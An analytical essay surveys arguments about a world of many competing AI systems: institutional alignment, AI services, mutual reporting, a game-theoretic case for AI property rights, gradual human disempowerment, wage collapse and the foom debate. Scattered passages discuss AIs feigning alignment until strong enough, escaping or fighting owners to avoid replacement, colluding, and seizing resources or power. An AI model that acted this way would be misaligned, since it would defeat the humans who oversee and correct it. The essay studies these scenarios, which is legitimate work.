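Developers commonly align a model by asking people which of its answers they prefer and training it to give more answers like those. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and they don't think it can work for billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead. Human societies have courts, markets and bureaucracies, with roles and rules that stay the same whoever fills the roles, so they don't rely on everyone being good. A courtroom, for example, works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury are supposed to do. Evans and colleagues want digital equivalents of these institutions for AI agents.

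Evans and colleagues' main example is government. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for bias, and an AI in the judicial branch might check whether the executive branch's AI assesses risks constitutionally. Suppose a government agency's AI scores defendants' likelihood of reoffending. The court's AI could rerun ten thousand cases with only the defendant's neighbourhood changed and report how far the scores moved, which no human clerk could do in a lifetime. Without such AIs, Evans and colleagues think, a regulator would be sending business graduates with spreadsheets to catch trading platforms whose AIs collude.

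The idea is attractive, but roles don't entirely replace virtue. A court can have all its judges, attorneys and juries in place and still fail because the judges take bribes. Human institutions work because enough of the people in them are willing to follow the rules, and someone would have to train AIs to be willing too. The institutions that check each other must also be independent in practice. If a court and the agency it checks bought their AIs from the same company, they would be separate mostly in name. Evans and colleagues argue for such institutions in a short essay and report no experiment, so nobody can yet say how much bad behaviour the institutions could withstand.

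### Services without a master

In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, questioned whether anyone needs to build a superintelligent agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, an advanced AI system is a service that delivers a particular result with a given amount of time and resources. Examples include translating a contract and checking the load on a bridge.

As *Multipolar AI is Underrated* explains, almost everything people do is a task of this kind, including creating a new service. Once services can do AI research, they can create whatever services the collection still lacks. The collection could then do everything a superintelligence could do, although no part of it would have an overall goal. Someone who wanted a malaria drug might use one service to search the literature, another to design molecules and another to plan the trials. Each would stop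 when it had delivered its result, and none would have much reason to resist a shutdown, because none would have long-term plans.

The obvious objection to Drexler's model is that users want agents. A woman who runs a small business would rather tell an AI to find her some customers and leave it to work than order forty services and fit the results together, and she will pay more for an AI that lets her. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, which is sympathetic to Drexler's model, concedes that developers are moving towards agents. One of its examples of specialised tools working together is Stanford's "Virtual Lab", where a "meta agent" directs several other agents that use tools such as AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Either a human decides what the services are for, which limits the work to a human pace, or an AI decides, which makes that AI an agent.

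The services model looks weaker as a forecast than it did in 2019. It is still decent design advice, since an AI with a narrow job and narrow permissions can do less damage, even if an agent is giving it orders.

### Informers and locks

If AI agents are coming anyway, perhaps they can watch each other. David Brin, a science fiction writer, argued in 2023 for making AIs into rivals that gain by reporting one another's misdeeds. For example, an accounting AI could earn a reward by proving that another firm's AI had falsified its books. It would be better than a human auditor at spotting the tricks and would work as fast as its target. Humans would only have to judge the evidence, which is often much easier than finding it. An auditor might need months to find a fake invoice, but once it is found, anyone can check it by calling the supplier named on it.

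AIs might have their own reasons to want this kind of order. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes a social contract between humans and AIs, argues that the contract would benefit AIs partly by protecting them from one another. An AI that helped overthrow humans would then have to live with partners who had just broken all their agreements, with no court left to restrain them.

For mutual reporting to work, informers must survive reporting, false accusations must be punished, and the reward for informing must exceed anything an accomplice could offer. The argument shows only that a well-designed society could give AI systems a reason to inform. Experiments can show whether real systems inform or collude.

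Watching each other is also useless if one unnoticed attack can kill everybody. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is probably the best-known advocate of speeding up defensive technology. Better defences are the most direct answer to Bostrom's black balls, because if they were good enough, they would make his "freedom tags" unnecessary.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives examples from computer security. seL4, the core of an operating system, lets each component access only the memory for which it holds explicit permission. An intruder who takes over one component gets very little else, and a mathematical proof shows that this isolation holds. Autonomous systems that used seL4 withstood a challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The essay also proposes paying people for using AI to find software flaws, and requiring the US National Security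 Agency to tell companies about the flaws it has discovered or bought.

AI will help attackers find flaws too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company thought it too dangerous to release publicly. But defenders can use the same ability if they get it first and have time to make repairs.

Defence is a strong argument for many AIs in some fields, but only a hope in others. Defence is relatively easy in software, because a repair costs almost nothing to copy. It is harder in biology, where a vaccine needs factories, trials and millions of people willing to take it. A society with perfect computer security could still lose half its people to an engineered virus. Even in software, people often choose convenience over good protection, and the same essay admits that many privacy tools are much harder to use and more expensive than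 the ordinary alternatives.

### More than one attempt

A single ruling AI would give its designers only one attempt to get it right. If there are many AIs of roughly similar strength, the others can contain a flaw in one of them and designers can correct it in the next model, so the world can survive a failure and learn from it.

Recent history gives this argument some support. Hardly anyone predicted that the leading AIs would be programs trained on enormous amounts of text, and much of the earlier research on alignment didn't obviously apply to them. Developers arrived at their present methods by trying things on weaker models and seeing what went wrong. Researchers in 2015 would almost certainly have failed to align one of today's models at the first attempt, without having seen anything like it. In a society of many AIs, developers would also have less reason to skimp on testing, because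 a developer that came second would lose some customers but survive.

Learning from failures only works if somebody notices them. If a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending, nobody gets a chance to learn. Flawed models may also stay in use after the flaw is fixed. If a company has sold a million copies of one, those copies may still be running when the corrected model goes on sale. And competition might make later models worse for humans, even if the first ones were well aligned.

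### Why both sides would attack

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that enough AIs will behave well. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to argue that humans could live in peace even with misaligned AIs, if the law let those AIs own property and make contracts.

In the basic game, each side can attack or leave the other alone. A human attack means shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. An AI attack means anything that stops humans from pursuing their own goals. Higher payoffs are better, and only their order matters.

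| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans leave the AI alone** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans expect the AI to attack, they do better to attack too, because they get 1,000 instead of nothing. If they expect peace, they still do better to attack, because they get 5,000 instead of 3,000. The AI can reason the same way, so both attack and get 2,000 in total, when peace would have given them 6,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the two states that each built a drone army faced one too.

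Salib and Goldstein think present law pushes the two sides into this game. An AI is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by 40%, the owner will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI has no free time or money to pursue the other 60% of its goals, so it can pursue them only by escaping or fighting. If it resists, the police and eventually the army will take the owner's side. The owner keeps the profit from replacing the AI, but everybody shares the risk that it will retaliate. A limited attack is dangerous for either side, because the other might recover and hit back.

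The result depends on assumptions, especially that attackers have an advantage over defenders. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games could fit the situation, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, since it already expects to be switched off. Being kinder to it doesn't help much either. Suppose the law forbids people to delete an AI but still lets them make it work for them all day. Salib and Goldstein give the obedient AI a payoff of 1,500 in this case and the humans 3,500. The AI now prefers obedience to a war worth 1,000, so there is peace. But if the humans became more generous and left the AI alone, it could gain by attacking them, so they have to exploit it to stay safe.

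This peace is also fragile. The AI must get more than 1,000 or it will fight, and the humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting it, so the two need more than 4,000 to share. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would satisfy both, although the original dilemma would remain. The humans would also be funding the AI's protection themselves, and an AI would reasonably doubt that they would continue, particularly if they could see it growing stronger.

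### Trade as a reason for peace

A contract makes both parties better off, so neither has to give anything up to get the other to behave well. Salib and Goldstein start with a simple sale. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets a payoff of 5 and the seller gets 0, so the two never trade and each stays at 1. With a court, whoever cheats has to pay damages, which leaves each of them with 2. An honest sale gives each of them 3, so both are honest.

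Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it. But they can make ordinary deals that are small enough for courts to enforce. For example, an AI that needs computing power for its own projects might design a vaccine in return for some.

An attack can happen only once, while trade can go on indefinitely. If each side earns 3 per deal, it will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 deals, more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that people and AIs who expect to keep trading have a selfish reason to keep the peace.

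Contracts are of little use to an AI without other rights. It must be able to own what it earns, or its owner will take it. It must also be able to sue people who damage it. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized its victims' wealth. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese ones because they couldn't collect debts from anyone the Inquisition imprisoned. Corporations already have all these rights, though nobody thinks they are conscious. The proposal requires only that AIs respond to incentives, not that they have feelings.

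The example leaves out discounting, the practice of valuing a later gain less than an immediate one. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean more deals were needed before peace became the better choice. But if each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000, and attacking is still the better choice. A 0.1% risk at each deal that the other side will end relations has the same effect. With these numbers, trade is the better choice only if the discount is below 0.06% per deal, or if the deals keep getting more valuable. Salib and Goldstein do expect trade to make both sides enormously richer over time, so much of their case depends on that expectation.

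Contracts also leave the bad outcome possible, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack first. But a side that expects peace now does better to keep it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes conflict between humans and AI as this sort of game from the start, with one peaceful equilibrium and one hostile one. The outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. Law could matter a great deal here even if nobody could enforce it perfectly, because a public rule gives both sides a reason to expect the same thing.

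A more serious problem is that the gain from attacking never grows in the model. A real AI might trade honestly for ten years, get rich, and attack when it was almost sure to win and there was far more to take. Salib and Goldstein consider the danger that AIs would use their contracts to gain power, and think it smaller than it seems. They would also refuse AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep secrets, since each could suddenly upset the balance. They see no clear need to give AIs the vote, since foreign companies do business under the protection of the courts without it.

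The game also has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". *From Conflict to Coexistence* criticizes this, while admiring the proposal. Salib and Goldstein reply in effect that the first human-level AI may well be a single actor, if its copies share goals and can coordinate. Strangely, then, the most carefully worked-out argument for a society of many AIs concerns a society of two. More players could help, because an AI that attacked humans would also be attacking the customers of every other AI, but they could also hurt, because humans would need to expect peace from all of them and one attacker might be enough.

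The evidence that trade promotes peace among humans is encouraging but mixed. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Most studies of countries also link trade with peace. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they fought each other in the First World War, and Salib and Goldstein themselves mention that war as a possible case of a power attacking before its rival grew too strong.

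### What humans would have to sell

Trade keeps the peace only while humans have something to offer. At first this could be land, computers and other resources, but those deals end once the AIs have bought what they want. After that, peace depends on the AIs still wanting human labour.

Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could remain useful even if AIs became better at everything, because of comparative advantage. For example, Alice is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, needs an hour and charges $300. Doing the return herself would cost Alice $500 in lost earnings, so she hires Betty even though Betty is slower.

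An AI whose only goal was to find prime numbers might still hire people. If computer chips were its scarcest resource, any chip it used to steer a repair robot would be unavailable for finding primes. It would do better to pay a human, perhaps with the formula for a vaccine, to look after the servers. More intelligence wouldn't change this, because the AI would never run out of primes to look for.

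But this argument depends on whether computer chips or energy is the scarce resource. Humans can live without chips, but they need energy. If energy were the AI's limit, it would do the repairs itself because that would take less energy than having humans do them. It would also have a strong reason to take over the power supply and leave humans without any. Salib and Goldstein consider both kinds of scarcity plausible. Comparative advantage also guarantees only that some trade is worthwhile, not that humans would earn enough to live on.

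### Rules for an economy of agents

AIs that trade with humans will also trade with each other, much faster than anyone can supervise. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines how such markets might work. For example, two families might want the same hotel room in the same week. Their AI assistants would negotiate with the hotel's agent, and one assistant would give up the room in return for credit in a special currency for agents, which it could spend later on something its family wants more.

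Tomašev and colleagues, who work mostly at Google DeepMind, call such a market a "sandbox economy". They are particularly interested in how easily trouble can spread between it and the ordinary economy. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and a crash among AI agents could spread in the same way. A separate currency would partly contain the damage, especially if people supervised its exchange for ordinary money. The separation could never be complete, because a market that couldn't affect the outside world would be useless. Keeping the two economies apart would also require many parties to agree. Tomašev and colleagues think that without deliberate planning, an agent economy will emerge by accident, with hardly any barriers.

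Inequality is harder to fix with a firebreak. Early studies suggest that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Even an advantage of a few pounds per deal could matter a lot if an assistant bargains a thousand times a week, rather than twice a year as a person might.

Holding AI agents liable requires a way to identify them. Creditors would care what an agent is, although Evans and colleagues say this matters less than whether it can fill its role. An agent that can copy itself could borrow money through one copy, move it to another and let the first go bankrupt. A court would have to decide which copies count as one debtor, and Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs. Tomašev and colleagues recommend verifiable credentials, which let an agent prove facts about itself to strangers. A rule could also require every agent to have a deposit or a human guarantor.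 Property rights would help too, because fines can deter an AI with savings to lose, as they deter a company.

Reputation has a similar weakness. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that people in close-knit communities often settle disputes with little help from the law, because they have to go on living together. Agents that meet once, for a fraction of a second, lack that continuing relationship. Reputation depends on reliable identities too, because a cheat's record is worthless if the cheat can come back under a new name the next minute.

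*Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a possible substitute for trust, in which AI agents read each other's source code before they agree to anything. An agent that could see exactly how its partner would respond wouldn't need to trust it. This could work well for short programs, but it is a long way off for large neural networks. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that even the developers of these systems can't see what they are trying to achieve.

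### If the AIs are much cleverer than people

Many of these arguments are strongest when AIs are about as capable as humans. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this about their own argument. They expect law to matter for "moderate-power" AIs, a wide range around human ability, because weaker systems are easy to control and much stronger ones could defeat humans. They don't put every superintelligence in the strongest group, since even a very clever AI might find humans useful or expect to lose too much in a war.

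| Argument | With AIs near human level | With AIs far beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Varied teams | Should find more than one model can | Should still do so, but this concerns discovery and not safety |
| Institutional alignment | Humans can fill important roles | Depends on AIs that check other AIs honestly |
| Services | Limit what each system can do | Meant as a substitute for a superintelligent agent, if users accept it |
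| Rivals who report | Humans can judge the evidence | Humans may not be able to follow it |
| Defensive technology | Can keep up in some fields | Proofs about software should last longer than defences against unknown weapons |
| Repeated attempts | People can correct many mistakes | One mistake may be the last |
| Contracts and property | Peace can pay both sides | Works only while AIs gain from human trade or fear a fight |

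Unusually, *Against Coercion* designs its contract for superintelligence from the beginning. It would give an AI ownership of its own weights and of the computing power it needs to exist, and nobody could take these away. It relies on self-interest to keep the AI loyal afterwards. This ownership is a much larger concession than an ordinary property right, because courts can seize a bankrupt company's assets but could not seize the AI's computers, and so would lose their most serious penalty.

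*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* raises the more basic difficulty that humans can no longer enforce any equilibrium once AI surpasses human abilities. Other AIs might enforce one for them, as police, auditors and judges. Humans would then keep their property for as long as those AIs thought it worth protecting.

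## The case that competition among AIs would push humans aside

Humans could lose their place in a society of many AIs even if every AI kept its contracts and respected people's property. Employers would stop hiring people because machines were cheaper, and companies and governments would then have less and less reason to care what people wanted. Those who fear this future disagree about whether it would end in extinction, poverty or comfortable irrelevance, but they all expect competition to cause most of the harm, without a coup or a war.

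### The price of a worker anyone can copy

Much of the chapter on multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) concerns wages. A shortage of human workers can last twenty years because people have to raise and train new ones, while a shortage of AI workers would last only until somebody ran more copies. Owners would have a reason to add copies as long as each one earned more than it cost to run, and the extra copies would push wages down until they barely covered the running cost. Thomas Malthus argued similarly in 1798 that human populations grow until most people earn just enough to survive. Richer countries escaped this partly because people chose to have fewer children, but the owners of profitable software would have every reason to keep copying it.

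Suppose a bookkeeper needs $60 a day to live, and an AI that does a day's bookkeeping costs $200 to run. Her job is safe for now. But if the running cost falls fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues estimated, the AI will cost $50 after one year, $12.50 after two and about $3 after three. Agencies that use the AI will undercut each other until they charge little more than that, and clients won't pay her much more than they pay an agency for the same work. Even if she does twice as much work as the AI, she can charge only about $6 a day. Higher demand for bookkeeping wouldn't raise her pay, because the agencies would run more copies of the AI.

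The bookkeeper might still get by if the cost of living fell. AI would presumably make food and clothes cheaper, although it would lower her rent less if data centres were competing for the same land. A shortage of chips might also protect her wage. If the chips that do her work could earn $100 a day designing drugs, their owner won't use them for bookkeeping at $12.50, and she can charge up to $100. Wages therefore fall to the chips' running cost only if manufacturers can make enough chips for both the more valuable jobs and hers.

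Machines have been replacing workers for two centuries, yet wages have risen because people became more productive at the remaining jobs. Bostrom uses the history of horses to argue that this may not continue. Carriages and ploughs made horses more useful for a long time, until cars and tractors replaced them. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding and stabling them. Bostrom also notes an important difference between humans and horses, which is that humans own capital.

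### A city of copied people

The economist Robin Hanson worked out an economy of this kind in far more detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). An "em" is an emulation of a particular person's brain that runs as software and thinks and feels much as that person did. Hanson assumed that engineers would be able to scan and simulate brains before they could build equally capable AI by other means. That looks unlikely in 2026, when language models are far ahead of any brain simulation. But most of his economics depends on cheap copying, so it would apply to other kinds of AI too.

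In Hanson's world, employers copy only the most productive people, so nearly all ems descend from fewer than a thousand humans. Ems work most of their waking hours for wages close to the cost of running them. A typical em thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy may double every month or so. A busy em can split off a copy to write one report, and the copy then stops running or retires to a slower speed.

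Ordinary humans can't compete with the ems and have to retire. As a group they could be very rich, because they start out owning most of what the ems work with and the economy grows so fast. But a person with no savings, insurance, family help or charity could starve. Hanson thinks the em era might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it.

The ems at least have human personalities. They joke, fall in love and take pride in their work. Bostrom worried that competition might remove even this if workers who didn't play or feel anything were cheaper. The result could be what he called a "Disneyland without children", an economy with astonishing technology and nobody able to enjoy it.

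### Companies with nobody to serve

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells a story in which shareholders die along with everyone else, even though they might expect to profit from cheap labour.

The scenario begins with competing technology firms that sell software that advises managers. Managers find that the software can do nearly all of their work, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. The human staff leave with generous redundancy packages. These companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail.

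People find it hard to object to the web because it sells them excellent goods at very low prices. US antitrust law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, and consumers are very happy with what they get. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving humanity or only placating it. By the time people are sure something has gone wrong, they depend on the web for their basic needs and can't shut it down. The web gradually uses up or ruins things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

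Critch then changes the details but keeps the ending. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, the banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries attract the companies with looser rules, and stricter countries have to relax their own or fall behind. He compares the process to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. Similarly, shutting down or fixing one company would achieve little if a competitor took its place. Critch wants AIs with a strong preference against pushing humans aside, but he also wants governments and companies to reduce the competitive pressure. He admits that nobody has worked out what level of pressure would be tolerable.

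The weakest part of the story is the companies' goals. Critch makes these goals opaque and has them come from training that rewarded whatever business practices worked early on, so the companies are misaligned almost from the beginning. A company whose AI served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, but it would not use up the air they breathe. This is a strong objection to the extinction ending, but a weaker one to lesser harms, because shareholders can gain when their company pollutes somebody else's river, as they can today. A company perfectly aligned with its shareholders would also have no obligation to people who own no shares and have no work to sell.

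### Why institutions have looked after people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to states and culture. People have some explicit control over these institutions as voters and customers. The institutions have also needed people to do the work, and the researchers think this has protected people more than most of them realise. Soldiers who can refuse orders limit a dictator, and taxpayers, clerks and teachers who can strike, emigrate or work slowly limit ordinary governments. AI that replaced them would remove this protection, even if people kept all their legal rights.

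Kulveit and colleagues support this with the example of rentier states, which live on oil or other natural resources and need relatively little tax from their citizens. These governments are often less accountable to their people, and a state that lived on taxes from automated companies might go the same way. Norway, however, found oil in 1969 and has remained a healthy democracy, probably because it already was one. Good institutions can evidently survive a change in a government's income, but Norway still needs its citizens to work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

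Losses in one sphere also weaken protection in the others. People without wages have less money for lawyers, newspapers and political campaigns, while automated companies have more to spend on lobbying. If AI systems write most of the news and keep many people company, they also influence what voters want. A government that falls behind its rivals may hand more decisions to AI to catch up. People usually use the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state, but here they would be losing influence over all three at once.

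Kulveit and colleagues compare humans in the worst case to cattle on an industrial farm, which live among efficient institutions but have no say in them. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats this as a risk that would remain even if developers prevented AIs from scheming against people.

### Which AIs spread

Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that selfish AIs would tend to win, which is a reason to expect the AIs themselves to get worse over time. Natural selection operates on anything that varies and competes, as long as some versions spread more than others. AIs meet these conditions because developers build many of them, customers drop the ones that do badly, and new models inherit much from successful old ones.

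*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense, so an AI can be selfish without wanting anything. For example, one coding assistant might write programs that people can check, while another writes better ones that nobody can follow. If customers in a hurry choose the second assistant and its developer builds the next model from it, people lose some control, though nobody planned it.

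Humans have some say in this because they decide which AIs to keep. Dog breeders got friendly dogs by choosing which animals had puppies, and selection could make AIs more helpful, since customers and developers want helpful AIs. But it is much harder to see whether an AI is honest than whether a dog bites, so customers would tend to select AIs that seem honest but may not be. Customers would also have less influence once AIs made most of the decisions about which AIs to keep.

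A more technical objection is that kind AIs can compete as hard as selfish ones if they are patient. An AI that wants to help people could first gather resources, exactly as a selfish AI would, and help them later. But people need help in the meantime. Suppose two groups of AIs start out equal. One puts everything into growth and doubles in size every year, while the other spends a tenth of its gains on people and grows by 90%. After twenty years, the kind group's share of the total has fallen from half to about a quarter, although the group is more than 300,000 times its original size, if physical limits haven't stopped it by then. The AIs helping humans would therefore have far more resources but a shrinking share of the power, and whether this was a disaster would depend on whether the other group left humans alone.

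### Cheaper than a chip

Comparative advantage makes it worthwhile for a lawyer to hire an accountant even if the lawyer is faster at accounting. It might likewise keep humans employed alongside AIs, but at wages too low to live on. Horses in 1950 still had a comparative advantage in some tasks, but their owners had better uses for the land that grew their oats.

In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out the wage in an economy where computers can do all valuable work and computing power keeps growing. Machines take over everything that would otherwise hold growth back, and humans may keep some of the less essential jobs. Nobody will pay a person more than the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which is why the bookkeeper could charge at most $100. The rest of the economy may then grow a hundredfold while her wage stays about the same, so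 workers' share of all income falls towards zero.

In Restrepo's model, people might earn a decent living indefinitely if replacing a person takes a great deal of computing and computing stays valuable, but not if it takes very little. Nobody knows how efficient AI will become, so the model can't be used to predict which will happen. Some jobs should also survive because customers prefer a human. People still pay to watch human chess players, who lost to machines long ago, and many would presumably prefer a human priest or nurse. But these jobs depend on customers who have money, and most people get their money from wages.

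Wages could also rise for years before they fell. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh treat work as a large collection of tasks, from simple to complex, with machines taking over the simple ones first. Workers move to the remaining tasks, and investment in machines makes them more productive, so wages rise if automation is slow enough. If humans can do tasks of unlimited complexity, wages may keep rising forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it, or even earlier if automation proceeds faster than investment.

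Labour statistics are therefore a poor early warning. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University reported, using American payroll records, that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13% in the jobs AI could affect most, relative to those it could affect least. Employment of older workers had held steady. The same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found that chatbots had practically no effect on earnings or hours. The two results are compatible, since firms may stop hiring beginners long before they cut anyone's pay.

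Both studies concern AI much weaker than the systems of late 2026, so they can show whether particular groups are losing work but not what would happen if AI could do nearly everything. Even a long run of rising wages would fit both the hopeful version of Korinek and Suh's model and the one that ends in a collapse. Because pessimists can treat rising wages as temporary, they ought to say what evidence would change their minds. Steady wage growth after AI had learned to do most office work without human help would be a good candidate.

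### Living on dividends

People who can't earn wages could live on what they own. If AI makes the economy grow much faster, even modest savings could be enough. At a return of 20% a year, which is far above normal, $50,000 would grow to about $310,000 in ten years. Humans could then live like the retired owners in Hanson's book, who do no useful work and have plenty of money.

The problem is that many people own almost nothing, so 20% of what they own would be little help to them. Wages currently soften this inequality, because even people with no savings can usually earn money by working. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that if machines could replace labour completely, wealth would steadily concentrate among those who saved most and earned the best returns. They think governments could prevent this only with heavily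 progressive taxes on capital, coordinated internationally so that capital didn't move to wherever taxes were lowest.

Human owners would face problems too. If the law also let AIs own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose, human investors would be competing with owners that had no children to raise and could reinvest nearly everything they earned. Shareholders also rely on courts to enforce their claims on a company. In a fully automated economy, owners would depend on officials, police and judges to protect claims that were worth more every year, while contributing less and less to producing the wealth.

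### A vote for a share

The natural remedy is for governments to tax the machines and give everyone an income. The economy would be rich enough to fund this, and voters who had lost their wages would have a strong reason to demand it.

Kulveit and colleagues point out that redistribution puts the whole burden on the state, though they don't object to it. A worker who dislikes one employer can look for another, but a person who lives on a government payment has only the government, which in their scenario no longer needs that person's taxes or labour. Even if the payment began as a right, it could shrink whenever somebody more powerful wanted the money.

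Pensioners are some evidence against the disempowerment argument. They mostly don't work, but democracies treat them well because they vote, so economic usefulness is evidently not the only source of political power. But workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and because pensioners are their parents. AIs would have neither reason to support humans. Pensioners also rely on elections that human officials run and human police protect, and the disempowerment argument is that AI might replace those people too.

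Economists have a more general reason to trust redistribution. According to a standard theorem, a government can, under certain conditions, reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting markets work. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, examines what else would have to be true in an economy with superintelligent agents. For instance, the agents must not secretly change what people want, since people's wants are the measure of whether they are better off. Officials must be able to verify what the agents have done. The law must also directly protect rights that money can't replace, such as the right to make one's own decisions. Perrier shows only that the theorem doesn't guarantee redistribution would work, not that it would fail.

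Timing therefore matters, because voters are in a strong position to secure a share of the machines' income while employers and governments still need people. A universal income that depended on a yearly budget would be easy to cut later. Shares in the companies, held in many separate accounts and protected by a constitution, would be harder to take away, though not impossible.

### People who fight back

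In most of these stories, people notice what is happening and do very little about it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks this makes the stories implausible. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues in particular for including only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, losing a job makes people poorer and weaker, but it can also make them angry enough to join unions, change governments or break machines.

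Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers, the Luddites, attacked power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects more of this, because many of the people whom AI threatens are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. He imagines two hostile camps, "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on AI and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost theirs. If enough people believe that superintelligence is close, they could even force governments to restrict AI before anyone builds it. He calls such a break the "social singularity".

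Jedlička also doubts that every country would go the same way. The European Union has strong labour protections, China's government controls its companies closely, and the United States mostly leaves firms alone. Countries could therefore automate to very different degrees. This is a good criticism of any forecast of a smooth, worldwide decline. Critch would reply that countries with strict rules may fall behind and have to give them up. That has happened in some industries, but many countries have kept expensive welfare states and environmental laws despite foreign competition.

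Resistance has worked best when the people resisting were needed. The writers could stop film production because studios couldn't yet make films without them. The Luddites were easier to replace, and Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was short-lived. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, strikes will lose force as automation advances, and a government with automated police would have less to fear from a riot. Jedlička's criticism therefore counts most against the early part of their scenario. He accepts that protest may fail or even strengthen those in charge, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt.

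### Whether the winners would be worth having

Hanson expects humans to lose control of the economy and doesn't regard this as a catastrophe. He notes that foragers would have hated much of farming life, and farmers much of modern life, yet few people now wish their ancestors had prevented these changes. His ems are numerous, capable and mostly glad to be alive. Someone who counts them as humanity's descendants can see their success as a kind of inheritance. That view is much harder to accept if the successors are AIs that feel nothing, or if people alive now have to starve to make room for them.

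In 2026, people who write about AI argued over whether competition would produce successors with values that humans could recognise. Optimists pointed to plankton, which compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean without one kind replacing all the others. Any kind that becomes very common gives its rivals more to gain by evolving against it. Optimists also argued that competition produced human kindness and honesty, because groups whose members trusted each other beat groups whose members didn't. They saw liberal democracy as a later invention of the same sort, which lets people who disagree work together. On this view, AIs that compete for long enough might discover trust, fairness and even something like friendship for themselves.

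Critics mostly accepted this history but doubted that humans would benefit. Cooperation benefits parties who can help or hurt each other, and humans have shown little fairness to most of the animals they overpowered. A very clever AI might also not need honest habits, because it could calculate each time whether cheating would benefit it. One critic observed that corporations already keep agreements and protect their reputations, but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

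The optimists conceded that cooperation is less valuable to an AI that is far stronger than everyone else, and that AIs able to merge might not need anything like human values to get along. They mainly suggested aligning as many AIs as possible from the start, so that the aligned ones could band together against the rest, and connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could keep up.

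## Would many AI systems stay many?

Competition among AIs can help or harm humans only while there are several of them. A world that starts with a dozen rival systems might keep them for centuries, or one might get so far ahead within a year that the other eleven no longer matter. The dozen could also end up under one owner without any AI defeating the others, if their developers merged or a government took them over.

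### The foom debate

In late 2008, Robin Hanson, who later wrote *The Age of Em*, and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. They called this going "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts.

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It uses the improvements to improve the tools again instead of selling them, and plans to continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

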